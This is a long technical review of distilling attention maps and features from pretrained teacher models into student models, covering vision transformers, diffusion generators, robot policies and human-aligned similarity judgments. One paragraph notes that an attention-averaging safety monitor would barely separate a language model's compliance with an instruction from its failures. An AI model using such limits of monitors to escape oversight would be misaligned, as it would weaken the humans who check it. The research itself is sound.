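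Copying the teacher's queries while the student learned its own keys and values gave 85.6, better than copying the finished attention maps. Copying only the keys gave 84.4, and so did copying only the values. Values carry the content that attention routes, so some of the pretrained content was useful too. Distilling the queries gave only 81.3. Li and colleagues suggest that a student struggles to learn useful keys while its queries are still changing, but say they don't fully understand why copying queries works so well.

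### The shortfall on unfamiliar images

The distilled and fine-tuned models performed equally well on ordinary ImageNet photographs, but their results differed on four test sets that differ from the training data: ImageNet-A (photographs selected because classifiers had misclassified them), ImageNet-R (paintings, cartoons and other renditions), ImageNet-Sketch, and ImageNet-V2 (a newly collected version of the original test set).

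| Test set | From scratch | Copy | Distillation | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A | 32.0 | 48.9 | 54.3 | 56.5 |
| ImageNet-R | 51.9 | 57.5 | 56.8 | 59.6 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 38.0 | 43.1 | 42.9 | 45.2 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 72.4 | 75.5 | 75.9 | 76.4 |

Distillation keeps most of the improvement over training from scratch, but it scores 0.5 to 2.8 points lower than fine-tuning on every set. Li and colleagues conclude that pretrained features help with unfamiliar images even when they are unnecessary for familiar ones.

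Attention distillation falls further short of fine-tuning when the teacher's pretraining data doesn't match the student's task. On the 2017 edition of iNaturalist, a collection of wildlife photographs, fine-tuning the ImageNet-trained MAE gave 75.9, distilling its attention gave 69.3, and training from scratch gave 49.7. Distillation still improved on training from scratch by nearly 20 points, compared with 26 for fine-tuning.

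### When copying attention does harm

In *Attention Transfer Is Not Universally Effective for Vision Transformers*, Qin, Yang and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with 20 teachers from 11 model families. They trained each student, a standard Vision Transformer of its teacher's size, on ImageNet for 20 epochs and compared it with the same architecture trained from scratch.

Seven families of teachers helped their students under both methods: DeiT, DINO, MoCo-v3, MAE, iBOT, SigLIP2 and SAM. The largest gain was 13.9 points. Four families hurt their students under both methods: CLIP, BEiTv2, DINOv2, and a version of DINOv2 with extra "register" tokens. The worst student finished 5.1 points below a model trained from scratch. DINOv2 and CLIP are two of the most widely used image encoders. Li and colleagues had used MAE, MoCo-v3, DINO and FLIP as teachers. The first three are among the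 seven that helped, and Qin and colleagues did not test FLIP.

The split persisted when two families from each group were trained for 100 epochs instead of 20, which suggests that it wasn't just slow learning in a very short run. It also appeared on iNaturalist and on the four shifted test sets. On ImageNet-A, for example, a student reached 9.2% from scratch, 17.6% with DeiT's attention and 6.0% with DINOv2's.

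To locate the problem, the researchers initialised different parts of a student from a teacher's weights and then trained the whole network. With a small DINOv2 teacher, transferring only the attention weights lowered the score by 1.6 points, transferring only the feed-forward weights raised it by 3.9, and transferring both raised it by 5.7. The attention weights were apparently useful when combined with the feed-forward blocks they had originally trained with, which suggests that the harm came from separating them rather than from the attention weights themselves. Transferring attention weights alone was harmful whichever layers were chosen, and also when only the queries, keys or values were transferred.

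The missing context turned out to be architectural. All four failing families have components that the standard student lacks:

- DINOv2, with or without registers, uses LayerScale, which multiplies each channel of a block's output by a learned number before adding it to the residual stream.
- CLIP has an extra normalization step before the first block.
- BEiTv2 has LayerScale and also a relative position bias, which adjusts attention scores according to how two patches are positioned relative to each other.

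Qin and colleagues added the missing components to the students with random starting values, so they carried nothing the teacher had learned. Transfer then helped in all four families. For the small DINOv2 model, Attention Copy's effect rose from −3.2 to +13.7 points, and distillation's rose from −1.5 to +10.2. BEiTv2 needed both of its components, since adding only one reduced the harm without reversing it.

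The components did not improve the student by themselves. Without transfer, the DINOv2-style student scored 60.1, compared with 63.1 for the standard one. This lower baseline slightly inflates the gain from transfer, but the 13.7-point gain still brings the DINOv2-style student to 73.8, well above the standard student's score from scratch.

### How strong is the architectural explanation?

The rescue is strong evidence because it changes one thing and reverses the result. Several other explanations also fail. Switching to a different attention loss didn't help, and raising λ made the failing students worse. Training data and objectives don't separate the teachers that transfer from those that don't, since CLIP and SigLIP2 both learned from pairs of images and text but only SigLIP2 transfers. The quality of the attention maps doesn't separate them either. Qin and colleagues scored how well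 each teacher's final attention map locates the main object in a photograph, and DINOv2 failed with a score of 69.8 while DeiT succeeded with 51.6.

The explanation of why the mismatch does harm is less convincing. After distillation from DINOv2, the standard student matched the teacher's attention maps almost exactly in its first nine layers but diverged sharply in the last three. With LayerScale added, it matched throughout. But removing the last three layers from the loss made the result worse (−3.2 points instead of −1.5), and weighting them ten times more heavily made it worse still (−8.6). The late divergence therefore seems more likely to be an effect of the underlying problem than its cause.

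Qin and colleagues are also unclear about what Attention Copy means in their study. They describe it as copying the teacher's attention projection weights and freezing them, but a student that applies those weights to its own features need not produce the teacher's attention maps. Elsewhere they treat the copied maps as identical to the teacher's by construction, which is true of the original method. Depending on which description is correct, the Attention Copy failures mean either that the teacher's maps were harmful or that the student never had them. The distillation results don't have this ambiguity.

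A cleaner test would be to pretrain two versions of a teacher that differ only in the component, then transfer attention from each. Qin and colleagues propose this test but have not run it, partly because the original training data for DINOv2 and CLIP is not public. The teacher and student are the same size in all their pairs, so the results don't cover the usual case of a small student and a large teacher.

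These results also qualify the earlier finding that attention is a better target than features. The finding held for an MAE teacher, where matching attention raised the score by 8.1 points and matching features raised it by 2.2. But with a DINOv2 teacher and a standard student, matching attention lowered the score by 2.3 points, while matching features raised it by 1.7. Adding LayerScale made attention the better target again. Matching features may therefore be safer for someone who has to distill across architectures.

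### Training length and the robustness gap

Li and colleagues attributed the shortfall on unfamiliar images to missing features without testing the idea. Ponnock (2026), in *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?*, tested it on a much smaller scale, using a 100-class subset of ImageNet and a ViT-S with about a fourteenth as many parameters as their model. All the students had the same MAE teacher and shared its architecture, so the mismatch Qin and colleagues found doesn't arise.

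The first step was to check that the students had copied the teacher's attention maps. On held-out photographs, the average KL divergence between teacher and student maps was 0.017 nats (the unit when the formula uses natural logarithms) for distilled students, 1.65 for fine-tuned models and 2.15 for models trained from scratch. By this measure, the distilled students ended up about 97 times closer to the teacher than the fine-tuned models did, even though the distilled students started from random weights and the fine-tuned models started from the teacher's own.

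Ponnock measured robustness as accuracy on the four shifted test sets divided by ordinary accuracy on the same classes. Training stopped once validation accuracy had stayed flat for 25 epochs, a standard way to save computation. With this rule, the distilled students were less robust than the fine-tuned ones in all three random seeds. Ponnock then reran the same distilled students without the stopping rule.

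| Seed | Epoch at which distillation stopped | Robustness gap when stopped | Gap after the full 300 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 145 | 0.0575 | 0.0044 |
| 1 | 220 | 0.0323 | 0.0013 |
| 2 | 290 | 0.0181 | 0.0110 |

Students that had stopped training earlier had larger gaps. After full-length training, two of the three gaps fell below 0.01, the threshold Ponnock had set in advance, and their 95% intervals include zero. The third stayed just above the threshold, with an interval from 0.0003 to 0.0217.

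The stopping rule did badly because robustness kept improving after accuracy had slowed. In seed 0, accuracy had reached 93% of its final value by epoch 119, while robustness peaked at epoch 294. Between epochs 119 and 174, robustness rose by 3.5 points and accuracy by only 1.2. The rule also ended training before the learning rate had finished its planned decline. When seed 0 stopped, the rate was still at 59% of its peak. The stopping point was close to arbitrary, since the three accuracy curves were nearly identical and small fluctuations determined when each one counted as flat.

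A comparison of two methods' robustness can therefore depend heavily on when training ends, especially if one method learns more slowly. The effect doesn't always go in the same direction. In image generators, the benefit of representation alignment fades late in training, as the next section describes.

Does this explain the gap that Li and colleagues found? It may explain part of it, but the numbers don't settle the question.

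Dividing the average shifted accuracy of Li and colleagues' models by their ordinary accuracy gives a gap of about 0.023, similar to the gap for Ponnock's stopped students. Their distilled ViT-L completed its 200-epoch schedule, so interrupted training cannot explain the gap, but too short a schedule could. Ponnock proposes testing this by distilling the larger model for longer.

The results also depend on how robustness is defined. Many researchers instead define it as how far a model's accuracy on shifted data exceeds what its ordinary accuracy would predict. Under that definition, robustness fell with longer training instead of rising, and the gaps at early stopping changed sign in two of the three seeds. The comparisons at full training length are less sensitive to the definition because those models have nearly equal ordinary accuracy.

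### Why the evidence points to features without proving it

A distilled student consists of routing, meaning where it attends, and features. The measured structure of its attention maps had reached its final value by epoch 24, but robustness kept improving for another 270 epochs, so that improvement probably came from the features.

Ponnock also changed the routing directly by adding a penalty to lower redundancy, which is high when different tokens all attend to the same places. At its strongest setting, the penalty lowered redundancy by about half the difference between distilled and fine-tuned models. The penalty did not reduce accuracy after full training. At matched accuracy, average robustness changed by no more than one point at every setting, with no trend.

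That null result doesn't rule out an effect of a few points, because with three seeds the uncertainty on each average ranged from ±2.6 to ±7.7 points. The penalty also reduced redundancy, but fine-tuned models have more redundancy than distilled ones, so the experiment doesn't test whether making a student's attention more like a fine-tuned model's would make it more robust.

The attention maps also varied slightly. Divergence from the teacher was 0.022 nats in the student that stopped first and 0.012 in the one that stopped last, and it was concentrated in the deepest layers, in the rows for the token that the classifier reads. These differences are tiny compared with 1.65, but nobody has shown that they are harmless. The study also didn't measure the features themselves, and once most of the gap has closed, missing features can explain only the small deficit that remains.

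On ImageNet-C, a test of synthetic corruptions such as noise, longer training also helped the distilled students but did not close the gap. The fully trained students scored between 0.707 and 0.712 on the same kind of ratio, compared with 0.722 for a model trained from scratch and 0.755 for a fine-tuned model. Only one fine-tuned model and one from-scratch model were tested on ImageNet-C, so the ordering could change with more seeds. So far, the gap has closed only on natural shifts, in one small model with one teacher and 100 classes.

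### Attention maps as evidence about a model

People often display attention maps over an image or a sentence to explain a model's decision. Language researchers argued about this practice well before the transfer experiments. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) studied recurrent text networks with a single attention layer on top. They reasoned that if attention explains a prediction, it should agree with other measures of each word's importance, and changing the attention should change the prediction.

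Neither held consistently. On film reviews, the rank correlation between attention and a gradient-based measure of importance was about 0.37, compared with about 0.65 in a simpler network that processes each word separately. The researchers then kept the rest of the network fixed and searched for very different attention weights that barely changed the output. In one negative review, the original weights emphasised "waste" and the alternative weights emphasised "was". The prediction was the same, although at most one of these words can be the main reason for it.

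Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but objected that the search chose new weights separately for each text and that no trained model had produced them. They were able to train complete models that kept the original predictions while using different attention, but this attention was less extreme than the weights the search had found. They also found that some of the tasks barely needed attention. On one news dataset, replacing the learned weights with equal weights lowered the F1 score, a measure of classification accuracy, only from 0.964 to 0.960.

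In an experiment close to Attention Copy, they froze the attention weights from a trained recurrent network and used them in a simpler network that saw each word without its context. On film reviews, the simpler network scored 0.905 with these weights, 0.888 when it learned its own, and 0.863 with equal weights. It scored 0.700 with weights from a model trained to attend differently from the original. The original weights therefore contained information about which words matter that a different network could use, even though the original network could make the same predictions with other attention weights.

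The vision results support both sides, because the two papers test different things about attention maps. The maps clearly contain useful information, since students gain so much by copying them. But a map leaves much about the model undetermined. When Ponnock's three distilled students stopped training, their maps were all nearly identical to the teacher's, yet their accuracy ranged from 82.5% to 88.0% and their robustness from 0.437 to 0.478. An overlay showing attention on a dog is therefore decent evidence about where the model gathered its information, but poor evidence that the model would recognise the dog in a sketch.

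*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) provides a language-model example closer to the concerns of safety monitoring. It examined instructions that tell a model not to produce a particular word. In the cases where most failures occurred, attention to the forbidden word within the instruction averaged 0.011 when the model failed and 0.012 when it complied. Attention to the words "Do not" averaged 0.006 either way. These figures are averages over all attention heads, so individual heads might still have differed between the two outcomes, but a monitor that tracked only the average would have shown almost no difference.

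## Aligning features with a pretrained encoder

Copying features has been a clear success in image generation, although it helped much less than copying attention maps when the teacher was an MAE and the student was a classifier. The best-known method is REPA (representation alignment), from *Representation Alignment for Generation* (Yu, Kwak and colleagues, 2024). Later studies dispute the paper's account of which teachers work best, and one study on robots found that the same technique can do a lot of damage.

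### How REPA works

A diffusion model generates images by removing noise. Each training example mixes a real image x with random noise ε to give (1 − t)x + tε, where t sets the amount of noise. The model learns to predict ε − x, the direction from the image to the noise. To generate an image, it starts from pure noise and repeatedly takes a small step opposite to the direction it predicts. Yu and colleagues mostly used SiT-XL/2, a transformer with 28 layers and 675 million parameters that processes a compressed version of the image, divided into patches.

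Yu and colleagues first examined a SiT trained in the usual way for 7 million steps. A linear probe could read object classes from its activations, but much less accurately than from DINOv2's. SiT's features became more like DINOv2's with longer training and larger models, but slowly. They concluded that learning good features was the bottleneck, and that a pretrained encoder could supply them.

In REPA, DINOv2 processes the clean image and produces a vector yₙ for each patch n. SiT processes the noisy version, and its eighth layer produces a vector hₙ for the same patch. A small nonlinear projector p converts hₙ to DINOv2's dimensions, and the model trains on

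L = L_denoising − λ · (1/N) Σₙ cos(yₙ, p(hₙ))

averaged over images and noise levels, where N is the number of patches. With λ at 0.5 or above, its exact value makes little difference. The teacher sees a clean image and the student a noisy one, so the student has to work out what the picture shows before it can match the target. DINOv2 and the projector play no part in generating images afterwards.

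Image generators are usually scored by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of a fixed image classifier's features on generated and real images. Lower scores are better. Ordinary SiT-XL/2 reached 8.3 after 7 million training steps, while the version trained with REPA reached 7.9 after 400,000. The reported 17.5-fold speed-up is the ratio of these step counts and leaves out the compute used to train DINOv2. REPA also improved the final result. With guidance, a sampling technique that pushes images harder toward the requested class, ordinary SiT scored 2.06 and the REPA version scored 1.80, or 1.42 when guidance was applied during only part of generation.

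Matching an early layer worked best. In a 24-layer SiT, moving the loss from layer 8 to layer 16 raised probe accuracy at the matched layer from 68.1% to 71.1%, but worsened FID from 10.0 to 12.1. Yu and colleagues suggest that the later layers need to be left unconstrained to model fine detail. The result is also an early sign that features can become better for recognition while the generated images get worse.

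### Which teachers help

Yu and colleagues found that every teacher they tried helped. The 24-layer model's score improved from 18.8 without a teacher to 12.5 with MAE and 9.7 with the best version of DINOv2. They concluded that encoders with higher linear-probe accuracy make better teachers. But larger versions of DINOv2 were no better as teachers than smaller ones, which they attributed to the smaller versions being distilled from the largest.

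Singh, Leng and colleagues (2025) tested the claim with 27 encoders in *What Matters for Representation Alignment* and found that it did not hold. PE-Core-G, with 1.88 billion parameters, has a probe accuracy of 82.8%, while PE-Spatial-B, a much smaller model derived from it, has 53.1%. After 100,000 steps, the student of PE-Core-G had an FID of 32.3 and the student of PE-Spatial-B about 21. SAM2-S, an encoder built for outlining objects, has a probe accuracy of only 24.1% but was a better teacher than PE-Core-G.

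Spatial structure among the patches predicted FID much better than probe accuracy did. One measure of this structure is the average cosine similarity between nearby patches in an image minus the average between distant ones. Across the 27 encoders, this measure and three similar ones correlated with FID at about 0.85 to 0.89 in absolute value, compared with 0.26 for probe accuracy.

Encoders differ in many ways at once, so the correlation alone is weak evidence. Singh and colleagues ran a more direct test by changing one teacher, DINOv2. They added increasing amounts of its summary vector for the whole image to every patch vector. Probe accuracy rose from 70.7% to 78.5%, while the student's FID worsened from 19.2 to 25.4. Adding the same vector everywhere makes the targets more alike, so a student can match them well with one description of the whole image, and training does less to make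 it learn what is where.

Their improved method, iREPA, makes two small changes to strengthen the spatial signal. The first normalizes the teacher's patch vectors within each image:

y = (x − γ · mean(x)) / √(var(x) + 10⁻⁶)

The mean and variance are computed over the patches, and γ sets how much of the mean to remove. The second change replaces the projector with a single convolution covering 3 × 3 patches, because the original projector lost some of the contrast between patches.

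| Teacher | REPA, 100K steps | iREPA, 100K steps | REPA, 400K steps | iREPA, 400K steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-B | 19.3 | 16.9 | 7.8 | 7.5 |
| DINOv3-B | 21.4 | 16.2 | 8.1 | 7.1 |
| WebSSL-1B | 25.5 | 16.6 | 9.4 | 7.5 |
| PE-Core-G | 32.3 | 18.1 | 10.4 | 7.8 |

These are FID scores without guidance. PE-Core-G goes from a poor teacher to a decent one, although neither change gives it any new information. Its patches evidently already contained useful spatial structure, obscured by a large component that they all shared. The benefit shrinks with training. By 400,000 steps, iREPA improves on REPA by only 0.2 points with DINOv2-B, so for a teacher that was already good, the changes mostly speed up training.

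### Why the benefit fades

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found in *REPA Works Until It Doesn't* that alignment can become a hindrance. When they switched off REPA's loss after 400,000 steps, SiT-XL/2 went on to do better than a model that kept it. Switching it off too early, after 100,000 steps, made the result worse.

They attribute this to the two models' different purposes. DINOv2 learned to recognise things regardless of small variations, so it discards fine texture that a generator needs. Early in training, the teacher helps because the student is still learning what objects look like and where they go. Later, the student has to learn details that the teacher's features contain little of, and the alignment loss pulls it back toward a coarser description.

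An experiment by Wang and colleagues supports the first half of this account well. When they blurred the teacher's images to remove all fine detail, the student improved early on by almost as much as with unblurred images, so the early benefit comes from coarse structure.

The evidence that the losses conflict later in training is weaker. The researchers used cosine similarity to compare the directions in which each loss would change the eighth layer's weights, where a negative value means that the directions oppose each other. For lightly noised images (t = 0.1), the similarity was 0.07 after 100,000 steps and −0.49 after 4 million, which is a real conflict. But between 300,000 and 600,000 steps, when the researchers say the conflict sets in, it stayed within about 0.04 of zero and changed sign several times. The alignment loss also doesn't strictly require the student to discard detail,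 since the student could keep its textures in dimensions that the projector ignores. If the losses do conflict, limited capacity is probably part of the reason.

Wang and colleagues' method, HASTE, matches DINOv2's features and attention maps, then drops both losses partway through training. Attention matching alone lowered FID from 24.3 to 13.6 after 40 epochs. This is a little surprising, since DINOv2's attention maps harmed the standard classifiers that Qin and colleagues trained. SiT's blocks scale their outputs with learned gates, which may serve the same purpose as the LayerScale component those classifiers lacked, but Wang and colleagues don't test this.

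After 100 epochs (500,000 steps), FID was 8.1 with both losses kept on and 5.3 with both dropped at epoch 50. At 400,000 steps, however, the model with the losses still on had been ahead, so the later gap is weak evidence for the size of the benefit. With guidance, HASTE reached an FID of 1.42 after 500 epochs, the same score that REPA reached after 800. Dropping the losses early therefore seems to save a good deal of computation without improving the final quality.

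### Robot policies

REPA's student starts from random weights, so almost any sensible features are better than its own. *Representation Alignment Is Only as Good as the Teacher's Behavioral Structure* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies students that are already good. They are vision-language-action models, which take camera images and an instruction and output robot movements. These models learn visual features in pretraining, and developers then fine-tune them to imitate expert demonstrations. Some developers add an alignment loss to try to improve the models' grasp of three-dimensional space.

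The main student, π0.5, learned 16 simulated tasks from 50 demonstrations each. Zhang and colleagues paired it with 14 teachers, 11 of them off-the-shelf vision encoders. They tested each resulting policy on 800 attempts in the familiar environment and 800 in one with added clutter and random textures and lighting.

Without a teacher, π0.5 succeeded in 84.0% of familiar attempts and 58.1% of perturbed ones. The best off-the-shelf encoder added a quarter of a point in the familiar setting, but all 11 made the policy worse in the perturbed setting, by 10 to 39 points. One of them, VGGT, is trained on 3D geometry and was meant to improve spatial precision. In a longer run, the policy trained with VGGT was 5 points ahead in the familiar setting after 5,000 steps, but the lead had vanished by 25,000. By 50,000 steps, the policy was 13 points behind in the perturbed setting, mostly because it misplaced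 the gripper when grasping.

Neither of the measures from image generation predicted success in the perturbed setting. The correlations were 0.17 for probe accuracy and −0.52 for spatial structure, neither statistically significant. Zhang and colleagues reasoned that a policy needs features that group together situations calling for the same action. For example, the grasp should change if the block moves a few centimetres, but not if the tablecloth is replaced.

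Their behavioral structure metric (BSM) measures this directly. For each moment in the demonstrations, it finds the 10 most similar moments from the same task according to the teacher's features. It then compares what the expert did over the next 50 steps:

BSM = 1 − (average difference in actions from the 10 neighbours) / (average difference from random moments)

If the neighbours' actions differ by 0.2 on average and those at random moments by 0.5, the score is 0.6. A score of 0 means the features are no better than chance at finding moments that call for similar actions. Across the 14 teachers, BSM had a correlation of 0.87 with success in the perturbed setting.

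That figure depends heavily on the extremes. The 14 include an untrained network, which scored 0.08, and an "oracle", which scored 0.67. Among the 11 off-the-shelf encoders, the published scores give a correlation of about 0.74, and it drops to roughly zero without the two lowest scorers. BSM can therefore identify a very poor teacher, but it doesn't rank the plausible ones. For example, the student lost 22 points with DINOv2, which had the highest BSM of the 11, and only 10 with VGGT, which ranked sixth.

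Zhang and colleagues also propose that a teacher helps when its BSM is higher than the student's. All 11 encoders scored below π0.5, which fits. They also tried DINOv2, with a BSM of 0.509, on four students:

| Student | Student's BSM | Success without alignment (%) | Change with DINOv2 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 0.314 | 17.5 | +8.3 |
| SmolVLA | 0.459 | 31.6 | +4.3 |
| π0 | 0.522 | 46.6 | −4.7 |
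| π0.5 | 0.544 | 71.1 | −11.9 |

The same teacher helps two students and harms two, and the effect changes sign where the theory predicts. But ranking the students by ordinary success rate gives the same order, so the explanation may be that weak students gain from outside help and strong ones lose. A π0 policy fine-tuned on the same tasks is also a counterexample to the theory. It had a higher BSM than π0.5 (0.64 against 0.50 in the perturbed setting), but using it as a teacher lowered perturbed success by 9 points.

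The oracle, another π0.5 trained on demonstrations from perturbed environments, was the only teacher that improved π0.5. It raised the student's success rate in perturbed environments from 58.1% to 83.1%, even though the student trained only on the familiar ones. The teacher's high BSM is only one possible reason for the gain, because the teacher had also trained on exactly the test conditions and shared the student's architecture and pretraining.

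The recipe is to choose a teacher with a higher BSM than the student and to stop aligning once the student's BSM levels off above the teacher's. On SmolVLA, this raised average success from 31.6% to 36.2%. Keeping the alignment loss on throughout gave 35.9%, so most of the gain came from alignment rather than from stopping it. On a real two-armed robot, the recipe succeeded in 22 of 60 trials, compared with 18 without alignment and 12 with VGGT as the teacher. The difference between 22 and 18 is too small to be good evidence that alignment helped.

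### Would the models converge anyway?

SiT's features drifted toward DINOv2's without any alignment loss. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that such drift is general, with networks trained on different data for different purposes converging on a shared statistical model of the world. One reason they give is that fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few. Another is that larger models are more likely to be able to express the best representation.

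They mainly measure how similar two models are by finding each input's nearest neighbours in both models and counting how many are shared. Among 78 vision models, those that did well on more tasks were also more similar to each other. Using captioned pictures from Wikipedia, they found that better language models were closer to vision models in which items they represented as similar, although the language models were given only the captions. They accept that this similarity has a limit, since a caption can't convey everything in a picture.

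Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Plato to Aristotle* that this evidence doesn't fully support the claim. Shared neighbours are a weak form of agreement, while the hypothesis implies that models agree on all distances, the strongest form in the paper's scheme. Two models can have identical neighbours for every input and still differ in geometry if one stretches large distances more than small ones.

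The overlap is also modest. When Shi and colleagues compared vision and language models on 256 captioned photographs, a typical pair shared about 0.9 of every 10 nearest neighbours, compared with 0.4 expected by chance. With 16,384 photographs, the figure fell to 0.09, against a chance level of 0.006. The drop is partly because the ten nearest neighbours in a larger collection are closer together, so the test requires finer distinctions. The models agree more than chance would predict, but mostly about broad similarity.

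Whether the overall geometry converges remains open. According to Shi and colleagues, *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) found that CKA's upward trend with model size largely disappears after a correction for chance similarity, and concluded that only local neighbourhoods converge. Shi and colleagues show that the correction alone can make the trend disappear when it is applied to the best-matching pair of layers. In the LLaMA-1 family, it changed the correlation between size and CKA from 0.68 to −0.85, though this is based on only three model sizes. When the layers were fixed instead, the trend kept its sign after the correction.

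*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) observes that if the convergence hypothesis is true, moving toward the common representation becomes a learning objective in itself, though researchers don't agree on what that representation is. If models do converge, any strong teacher would be a reasonable target, and matching would mostly save time. Current encoders are not that interchangeable. In image generation, the choice of teacher changed early FID by more than 10 points, and for π0.5 every off-the-shelf teacher made performance worse.

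If models converge only on which inputs are neighbours, or on the order of distances, a loss that requires matching the exact geometry is too strict. Shi and colleagues prove, for a small idealised model, that two common training objectives lead to the same order of distances but different geometries. A student trained to reproduce the teacher's exact geometry would then be copying a side effect of the teacher's objective. Losses that compare only the order of similarities would avoid this.

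### Choosing a target

Even within image generation, the best predictor of whether an encoder will be a good teacher depends on how the diffusion model uses that encoder. *Improved Baselines with Representation Autoencoders* (Singh, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compared two uses of the same 27 encoders. When an encoder served only as a REPA target, spatial structure predicted FID well (an absolute correlation of 0.89), and higher probe accuracy was associated with slightly worse images. When the encoder instead supplied the diffusion model's compressed space, probe accuracy predicted FID well (0.81) and spatial structure hardly at all (0.13). When the encoder was used both ways, the average of the two measures was the best predictor. The paper's final system, which also combines both uses, reached an FID of 1.06 in 80 epochs.

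A teacher that scores higher on its own benchmark is therefore not always a better target. The score measures only the teacher, while the value of matching depends on what the student lacks and what its task requires. Short trial runs with several candidate teachers can also mislead. For the robot, a trial in the familiar environment would have led to choosing VGGT after 5,000 steps. To be useful, a trial has to run close to full length and include conditions that the student didn't train on.

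## Whether judgment comes across

Judgment here means deciding which items are alike, which of two answers is better, and how sure to be. The most thorough test of whether a student model can acquire judgment by internal matching is AligNet, which Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025) describe in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*. They wanted to fix a weakness of vision models, which tend to miss broad relations between things. In one ordinary image classifier, for example, lizards sit close to some plants and fruits because of their texture, colour or background.

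### Giving a teacher human judgment

The human data came from THINGS, a collection of 4.7 million odd-one-out choices that 12,340 people made about photographs of 1,854 objects. The collection covers very few pictures, and when Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024), in the preprint of the same work, trained two students directly on these choices, the students overfitted. In almost every setting, they became worse at recognising ImageNet classes from a single example. The researchers therefore used the human data to correct a teacher, then used the teacher to label many more pictures.

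The teacher was SigLIP-So400m, a vision model that learned from pictures paired with text. The researchers froze its weights and fitted only a linear map with an added constant, x′ = Wx + b, so that the dot products between mapped vectors would predict which two pictures people find most alike. Each human response records a choice but not how close the decision was, so they first used a statistical model called VICE to estimate the probability of each possible choice, then fitted the map to those probabilities. They also penalized W for departing from a simple rescaling, to preserve the finer distinctions SigLIP had already learned.

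The map raised the teacher's agreement with human choices from 44.2% to 61.7%. Chance is 33.3%, and the ceiling is about 66.7% because people disagree with each other.

The researchers used the mapped vectors to sort ImageNet's 1.3 million training images into 500 clusters. They drew 10 million triplets, each with two images from one cluster and one from another. Students trained on triplets drawn completely at random were clearly worse.

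### One triplet, from similarities to loss

Suppose a triplet shows a lizard, a cat and a fern. The teacher's three dot products, s, become probabilities p, which serve as the soft label. The student's dot products, u, become probabilities q in the same way, except that they are first divided by a temperature of 100:

pₖ = exp(sₖ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

qₖ = exp(uₖ/100) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ/100)

L = Σₖ pₖ log(pₖ / qₖ)

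The numbers below are invented, but the calculation is AligNet's.

| Most similar pair | Teacher's similarity | Soft label | Student's similarity | Student's probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lizard and cat | 3 | 0.84 | 100 | 0.24 |
| Lizard and fern | 1 | 0.11 | 200 | 0.67 |
| Cat and fern | 0 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.09 |

The teacher's odd one out is the fern, while the student's is the cat. The loss is 0.81. It would fall to 0 if the student's similarities became 300, 100 and 0, or any three numbers with the same gaps between them. As with other similarity-matching losses, the student can rotate its whole representation without penalty. A second term in the loss keeps the student's weights near their pretrained values to preserve what it learned in pretraining.

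The student also learns from the soft label how sure to be. Here the label's entropy is 0.52 nats, about half the maximum of 1.10 for an even three-way split. For a triplet with no obvious answer, the label would be close to even, and the loss would penalize a student that strongly preferred one pair.

### How closely the students agree with people

Muttenthaler and colleagues tested the students on Levels, a new set of odd-one-out choices they collected from 473 people. Coarse triplets show three different kinds of thing, fine-grained triplets show three images from one category, and class-boundary triplets show two images from one category and one from another.

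Agreement with people improved most on the coarse triplets, where seven students rose from 35–57% to 66–69%. People agree with each other only 61.9% of the time, but the students' higher scores don't make them better judges than people. The researchers scored each model against the majority choice of five participants, and each participant against the majority of the other four. A model that has learned the typical answer can match the majority more often than an average person does, because it lacks any one person's quirks.

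On fine-grained triplets, the students reached 59% to 63%, still below the human figure of 65.9%. Any improvement is a little surprising, because THINGS has only one picture per object, so it contains no comparisons within a category. One student, DINOv1, scored 62.9% both before and after.

The students' uncertainty also became more like people's. The researchers measured how hard people found each triplet by how long they took to answer. On coarse triplets, the rank correlation between these times and the models' entropy rose from between −0.01 and 0.18 before training to between 0.48 and 0.51 afterwards. Response time is a rough proxy, since its correlation with how much the participants disagreed was only about 0.33. But the training data contained no response times, so the students could not have simply fitted them.

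### What the human data contributed

A student might improve just because SigLIP is a strong model, regardless of what its teacher learned from people. To check, Muttenthaler and colleagues repeated the procedure without the human-fitted map. They also tested the human choices without a teacher, using them to fit a map to each student's own features. The table shows percentage agreement on coarse triplets.

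| Student | Original | Matched to unaligned teacher | Own map, no teacher | AligNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 40.1 | 58.8 | 46.3 | 67.1 |
| ViT-B | 36.1 | 56.2 | 41.0 | 67.7 |
| ViT-L | 35.5 | 57.8 | 41.8 | 68.6 |
| CapPa | 43.0 | 53.6 | 66.7 | 66.1 |
| DINOv1 | 52.4 | 55.9 | 57.8 | 65.7 |
| DINOv2 | 57.4 | 49.4 | 66.1 | 68.6 |
| SigLIP-B | 46.9 | 51.7 | 68.2 | 68.5 |

The effect on judgment depends on what the teacher has learned as well as on matching itself. Matching the unaligned teacher raised agreement by about 10 points on average, compared with 23 for AligNet. DINOv2, which started with a higher score than the unaligned teacher, lost 8 points and ended close to the teacher's 50.2%. Matching the unaligned teacher also weakened the link between DINOv2's uncertainty and human response times on all three kinds of triplet.

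The three ViT students, which had learned to classify ImageNet photographs, got about two thirds of their gain from the unaligned teacher. They also surpassed that teacher, possibly because the clustered triplets emphasise broad categories whichever teacher labels them.

The "own map" column helps separate holding a judgment from expressing it. A model holds a judgment if a simple reader can recover it from the activations, and expresses it if the model's own answers reflect it. CapPa, which learned by writing captions, and SigLIP-B evidently held most of the information people use to judge similarity. Their raw distances didn't reflect it, but a linear map brought it out about as well as AligNet did. The ViT classifiers gained only about 5 or 6 points from such a map, so they probably lacked this information in any easily readable form and had much more to learn from matching.

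In a further check, 49 people rated the 200 pairs of images on which the AligNet and unaligned versions of ViT-B disagreed most. Their ratings correlated at 0.64 with AligNet's similarities and −0.12 with the unaligned version's. The instructions were to ignore superficial visual features, which favours a model that groups things by meaning, but the gap is still large. On an older set of human ratings, AligNet clearly helped with animals and automobiles but had no apparent advantage for fruits, furniture or vegetables. The researchers suspect that THINGS covers those categories less well.

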